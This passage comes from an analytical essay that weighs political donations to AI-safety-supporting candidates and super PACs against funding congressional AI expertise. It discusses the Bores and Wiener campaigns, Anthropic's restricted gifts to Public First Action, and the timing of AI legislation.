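Public First's network spent roughly $12 million supporting Bores, according to a Politico report just after the primary, or about $15 million by Stan's count in November. Assuming a fellowship costs $150,000 a year, that money would have paid for 80 to 100 fellowship years. One hundred is enough to put an AI specialist in 50 congressional offices for a full two-year term.

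If every fellowship year were as valuable as the expertise in the worked budget, 100 of them would add 4.5 points to the law. But fellowship programmes would run short of good applicants and interested offices long before reaching 100. If the average year were worth only a quarter as much, the fellowships would add about 1.1 points. That is slightly more than a guaranteed victory for Bores would add if he were one point better than Lasher, and much less than if he were four points better. The $15 million didn't guarantee a victory.

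Bores's loss doesn't by itself show that backing him was a mistake, since Neyman gave him only a 30% chance of winning two months before the primary. Public First had a second aim. Its co-leader, Brad Carson, told Politico that the loss was "a tactical defeat" but a "strategic victory", because it showed how much money AI safety supporters could raise. A person familiar with Leading the Future's strategy said the network was unlikely to attack another candidate in the same way. Adam Kovacevich, who runs a technology trade group, dismissed the claim of a strategic victory as spin.

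If the spending made dozens of legislators more willing to sponsor AI bills, it could have been worth more than the fellowships. So far, the evidence that it did is mostly the opinions of people on the winning and losing sides.

### Why some advocates chose campaigns

Neyman argued that electing Bores would reduce the risk of an existential catastrophe, such as human extinction, by about one in 5,000. He thought the risk would be five percentage points lower if government decisions on AI were generally wise rather than generally unwise. He gave Congress 10% of the responsibility for those decisions, guessed that Bores would make Congress 2% better on AI, and doubled the result to include what Bores might do in other jobs.

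Dickens checked only the chance of winning, and pointed out that the effect on legislation is much harder to estimate. A critic commenting on Neyman's post thought a ban on frontier AI development was humanity's best hope, and worried that Bores might oppose one because he supported AI innovation. In this critic's view, Bores might not have improved the law at all.

Neyman also compared electing Bores with funding expertise. He guessed that $500,000 to $1 million could create one additional career in AI governance, so $8.5 million, the amount he treated as equivalent to electing Bores, would create about ten. He thought ten such careers would probably be substantially less valuable than having Bores in Congress, though perhaps by less than a factor of ten. His estimate counts people who stay in the field, so it may undervalue what fellows who leave achieve during their year in Congress.

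In December 2025, Neyman went further and estimated that donations to Bores were about 25 times better than donations to standard AI safety charities, or ten times better for someone who cared only about preventing an AI takeover. In the worked budget, early contributions would be 25 times better than expertise only if Bores improved the law by about 79 points out of 100, even at Neyman's price of $105,000 per percentage point. The comparison isn't exact, because Neyman was considering more than one law and charities that do other kinds of work. But his conclusion depends heavily on how much one legislator matters.

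He made a similar case for Scott Wiener, a California state senator running for Nancy Pelosi's seat in the House. Wiener had sponsored SB 1047, an AI safety bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, and SB 53, a narrower one that became law in 2025. Neyman's *Consider donating to AI safety champion Scott Wiener* (2025) rated donations to him on the day he announced his campaign as 75% as good as launch-day donations to Bores:

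- 58% came from improving Wiener's chance of winning.
- 6% came from making Pelosi, who hadn't yet said whether she would run again, more likely to retire.
- 11% came from strengthening ties between Wiener and the AI safety movement after his difficult fight for SB 1047.

The last part resembles the access term in the model, though Neyman also considered whether other legislators would expect support after taking similar risks. He acknowledged that some advocates thought SB 1047 had mainly provoked technology companies to organise against AI safety laws, while others thought it had supplied ideas for later laws.

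Jeff Kaufman used to prefer giving through funds, whose staff have more time to find good opportunities. Contribution rules, more than any particular candidate, led Kaufman to give to campaigns. As Kaufman explains in *Coming Around to Political Donations*, most charitable money can't legally go to candidates, and very rich donors have the same contribution limits as everyone else, so an individual's few thousand dollars can fill a gap that a foundation can't.

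The blog post *Tech PACs Are Closing In On The Almonds* (Astral Codex Ten, 2025) proposed doing this on a larger scale. If 1,000 people gave $7,000 each, candidates would receive $7 million directly, which they value more than the same amount of super PAC spending. Transformer's *AI safety's 'hard money' may be its secret weapon in the midterms* (2026) reports that Anthropic employees had given campaigns more than $880,000 by the end of March, including $186,000 to Bores and over $110,000 to Wiener. A campaign can use this money to hire staff and choose its own message, whereas a super PAC may run an ad that embarrasses the candidate it supports.

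### Anthropic's restricted gift

Anthropic gave $20 million in February 2026 to Public First Action, the nonprofit linked to Public First's super PACs. When Transformer asked in April whether the gift broke the ban on political contributions by government contractors, Anthropic said it had barred the nonprofit from using the money to influence federal elections, according to *Anthropic’s donations can’t be used to influence elections* (Transformer, 2026). Many news outlets had assumed that the money would pay for election advertising.

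The company gave another $20 million in July and announced that neither gift could go towards influencing elections at any level of government. Anthropic (2026) said it wanted to make AI policy a more prominent issue, and argued that AI was advancing too fast for transparency rules alone to be enough. It wanted governments to be able to verify companies' safety claims and block dangerous models. Anthropic isn't a disinterested donor, because such rules would apply to it too.

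A gift that can't pay for election campaigns may still go to advertising rather than expertise. Public First Action ran advertisements saying that New Jersey "needs leaders like Congressman Josh Gottheimer" and asking voters to urge him to support AI safeguards. Such advertisements can make a legislator look good without telling anyone how to vote, so the tax authority may not treat them as political activity. They might help a bill by showing a member that voters care about it, but they don't help anyone draft it better.

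The gift could also let the nonprofit spend more of other donors' money on elections. Elections can't be its primary activity, which is usually taken to mean that it must spend less than half of its money on them. If Public First Action spent all $40 million from Anthropic on education and policy, it could spend almost $40 million from other donors on elections without breaking that informal limit. Nothing in the public record shows that it planned its budget this way.

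Before the restriction became public, Anthropic's apparent backing made Public First look like a credible rival to Leading the Future, and may have attracted other donors. Transformer argued that the network might be a "paper tiger" without Anthropic's money for elections. Yet by the end of June, Public First Action had raised more than $80 million, including $20 million in ten days, according to *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (Axios, 2026). By then, Anthropic had given only its first $20 million.

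### The price of taking sides

Advocates who enter elections risk starting a spending contest with richer opponents. In 2026, super PACs that wanted stricter AI rules spent $44.4 million and the industry's side spent $27.9 million, according to *The AI Factions* (Gage 2026). But AI companies and their investors could easily spend more next time. If $1 million of early contributions provoked $1 million of attacks from a super PAC, and those attacks were a quarter as effective per dollar, the value of the contributions would fall from 0.20 points to 0.15.

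Attacks can also help their target, as Neyman thought Leading the Future's attacks had helped Bores. That would make electoral giving look better, but advocates can't count on their opponents to repeat the mistake.

Accepting help can hurt a candidate as well. In 2022, a super PAC funded by the crypto billionaire Sam Bankman-Fried spent heavily on Carrick Flynn, a congressional candidate in Oregon who wanted better preparation for pandemics. According to *Some potential lessons from Carrick’s Congressional bid*, Flynn's opponents and the local media portrayed him as a "crypto shill", although he seemed to have little interest in crypto. He lost, and Kaufman concluded that donors should prefer candidates who have already won local office.

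Bores had won local office, but his opponents still accused him of being beholden to billionaires. Three-quarters of his campaign donations came from outside New York, many from wealthy supporters of AI safety, according to Transformer's *Alex Bores wants to fix Dems’ AI problem*. Local volunteers and small donations from the district would have been harder to attack.

Donating may hurt the donor's career, because federal records make contributions public. Neyman thought there was a 50% chance that a future employer in the federal government would discriminate against people who had given to Democrats. If it did, he guessed that a donation would keep a qualified AI policy researcher from getting a job 40% of the time, which makes the overall risk 20%. He therefore thought the decision to donate was a close one for many policy researchers, and advised against small donations that might harm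 a career without helping the candidate much.

One reader replied that nobody checks such records. Another, in the comments on *Consider donating to Alex Bores, author of the RAISE Act*, called this irresponsible advice and said current government employees had confirmed that the Trump administration was checking. A $3,500 donation could therefore be a serious mistake for someone whose best contribution to AI safety would be to work in government.

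Organisations that supply expertise have a similar problem. A Republican aide may stop asking a research group for help if its director funds Democrats, even if the research hasn't changed. Supporting candidates in both parties reduces this risk, though members may still resent a group that funded their opponents. Setting up a separate political organisation satisfies the law but won't reassure an aide who knows that the same people run both.

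This concern may explain why some big funders stay out of elections. A commenter on Neyman's update understood that Coefficient Giving, formerly called Open Philanthropy, avoids donating to candidates partly because doing so could damage its other causes. The commenter suggested that it support a pro-Bores super PAC anyway, to show critics that AI safety funders weren't allies of the AI industry, but then worried that the foundation's involvement might turn those critics against Bores.

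### Slow help, mostly for allies

Congressional offices already ask for the kind of help that fellowships and research provide, and a useful specialist can serve members of either party without first winning an election. But a fellow usually needs months to find a placement and learn how an office works, and a report that arrives after the committee has agreed on its text may be useless. If the work in the example had only an even chance of being ready in time, its value would fall from 0.30 points to 0.15, below that of early contributions.

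Elections are also slow. A donor who gave to Bores on the first day of his campaign in October 2025 would have had to wait more than 14 months for him to take office, and he would then have been a new member with no committee to chair. Funding expertise is therefore usually faster when a bill already exists and the funder has people ready to work on it.

Funding expertise has limited effect because legislators mostly use help with things they already want to do. If a committee chair opposes any regulation of AI companies, even an excellent draft won't get far. Funding more research won't change that, but replacing the chair might. Expertise is more useful with members who are undecided for technical reasons, since an engineer may be able to show them that a requirement is affordable. Before spending much, a funder could ask several offices whether they want the material and what would make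 them use it.

Rich opponents can also hire experts, but advocates can be useful without matching their spending. Even one engineer who can check a company's cost estimate may change the discussion.

### How the answer changes

The choice depends mostly on timing. When opponents control the committee and no bill can move, funding campaigns is more valuable because experts have nobody to help. Once a friendly member starts drafting a bill, expertise becomes more valuable, and contributions to committee members can help a little by gaining access. By the final vote, neither early contributions nor new research can change the text much. If the law leaves details to an agency, experts will have another chance to influence them.

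In late 2026, the timing favours expertise. The day after the election, Hashim (2026) wrote in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy* that the Democrats' victory had made strong AI legislation much more likely. New committee chairs will take over in January 2027, while anyone who wins a regular congressional election in November 2028 won't take office until January 2029. Advocates therefore can't influence a 2027 bill by funding candidates for 2028. They might still set some money aside for strong candidates who announce early.

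An issue's visibility changes what kind of pressure works. *Was this the AI election?* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that fewer than 0.5% of voters in a New York Times and Siena poll named AI or data centres as their most important issue. But Gage reports that 56% of voters in an NBC exit poll called them a crucial or major factor in their vote. Many people seem to care about AI without putting it first. Advocates can therefore use advertising and campaigns to press legislators on a simple question, such as whether Congress should override state AI laws. They will need experts for a clause that sets a revenue threshold or defines an audit.

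The better choice can depend on how much the donor has to give. The first few thousand dollars that a candidate raises should achieve more than the last few thousand of a $1 million budget. At Neyman's price of $105,000 per percentage point, an early $3,500 contribution would be worth about a quarter more than the same money spent on expertise in the worked example. It also requires no staff. A donor with $1 million can't give it all to one candidate, because at the legal limit of $3,500 each, it would take at least 286 people to give that much for a single primary. Beyond that limit, the donor has to choose between super PACs and expertise. In the example, expertise is the better choice unless the super PAC also changes how other legislators behave.

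Charities can't support candidates, so of the two they can fund only expertise. A company that wants to give to candidates directly needs a PAC. Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Sets Up PAC to Support Allied Lawmakers and Candidates* (2026) reports that Anthropic set up an employee-funded PAC in April, alongside its restricted gifts to Public First Action.

Spending on campaigns or expertise can have more effect in a state legislature than in Congress. A state has fewer legislators, so one determined sponsor can make a bigger difference, as Bores and Wiener did. In New York, leaders decide which bills get a vote, and Neyman credits Bores with using up much of his influence to get a vote on the RAISE Act. State legislators also tend to have few staff, which makes outside expertise more useful. Advocates should check each state's contribution limits, which differ from the federal ones.

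State laws also carry the risk that Congress will override them. If there is a 50% chance of that, the expected value of improving a state law falls by half, whether the improvement came from electing a better legislator or supplying a better draft. The risk of preemption is therefore a reason to spend more of the budget in Washington, but not to favour campaigns over expertise within a state.
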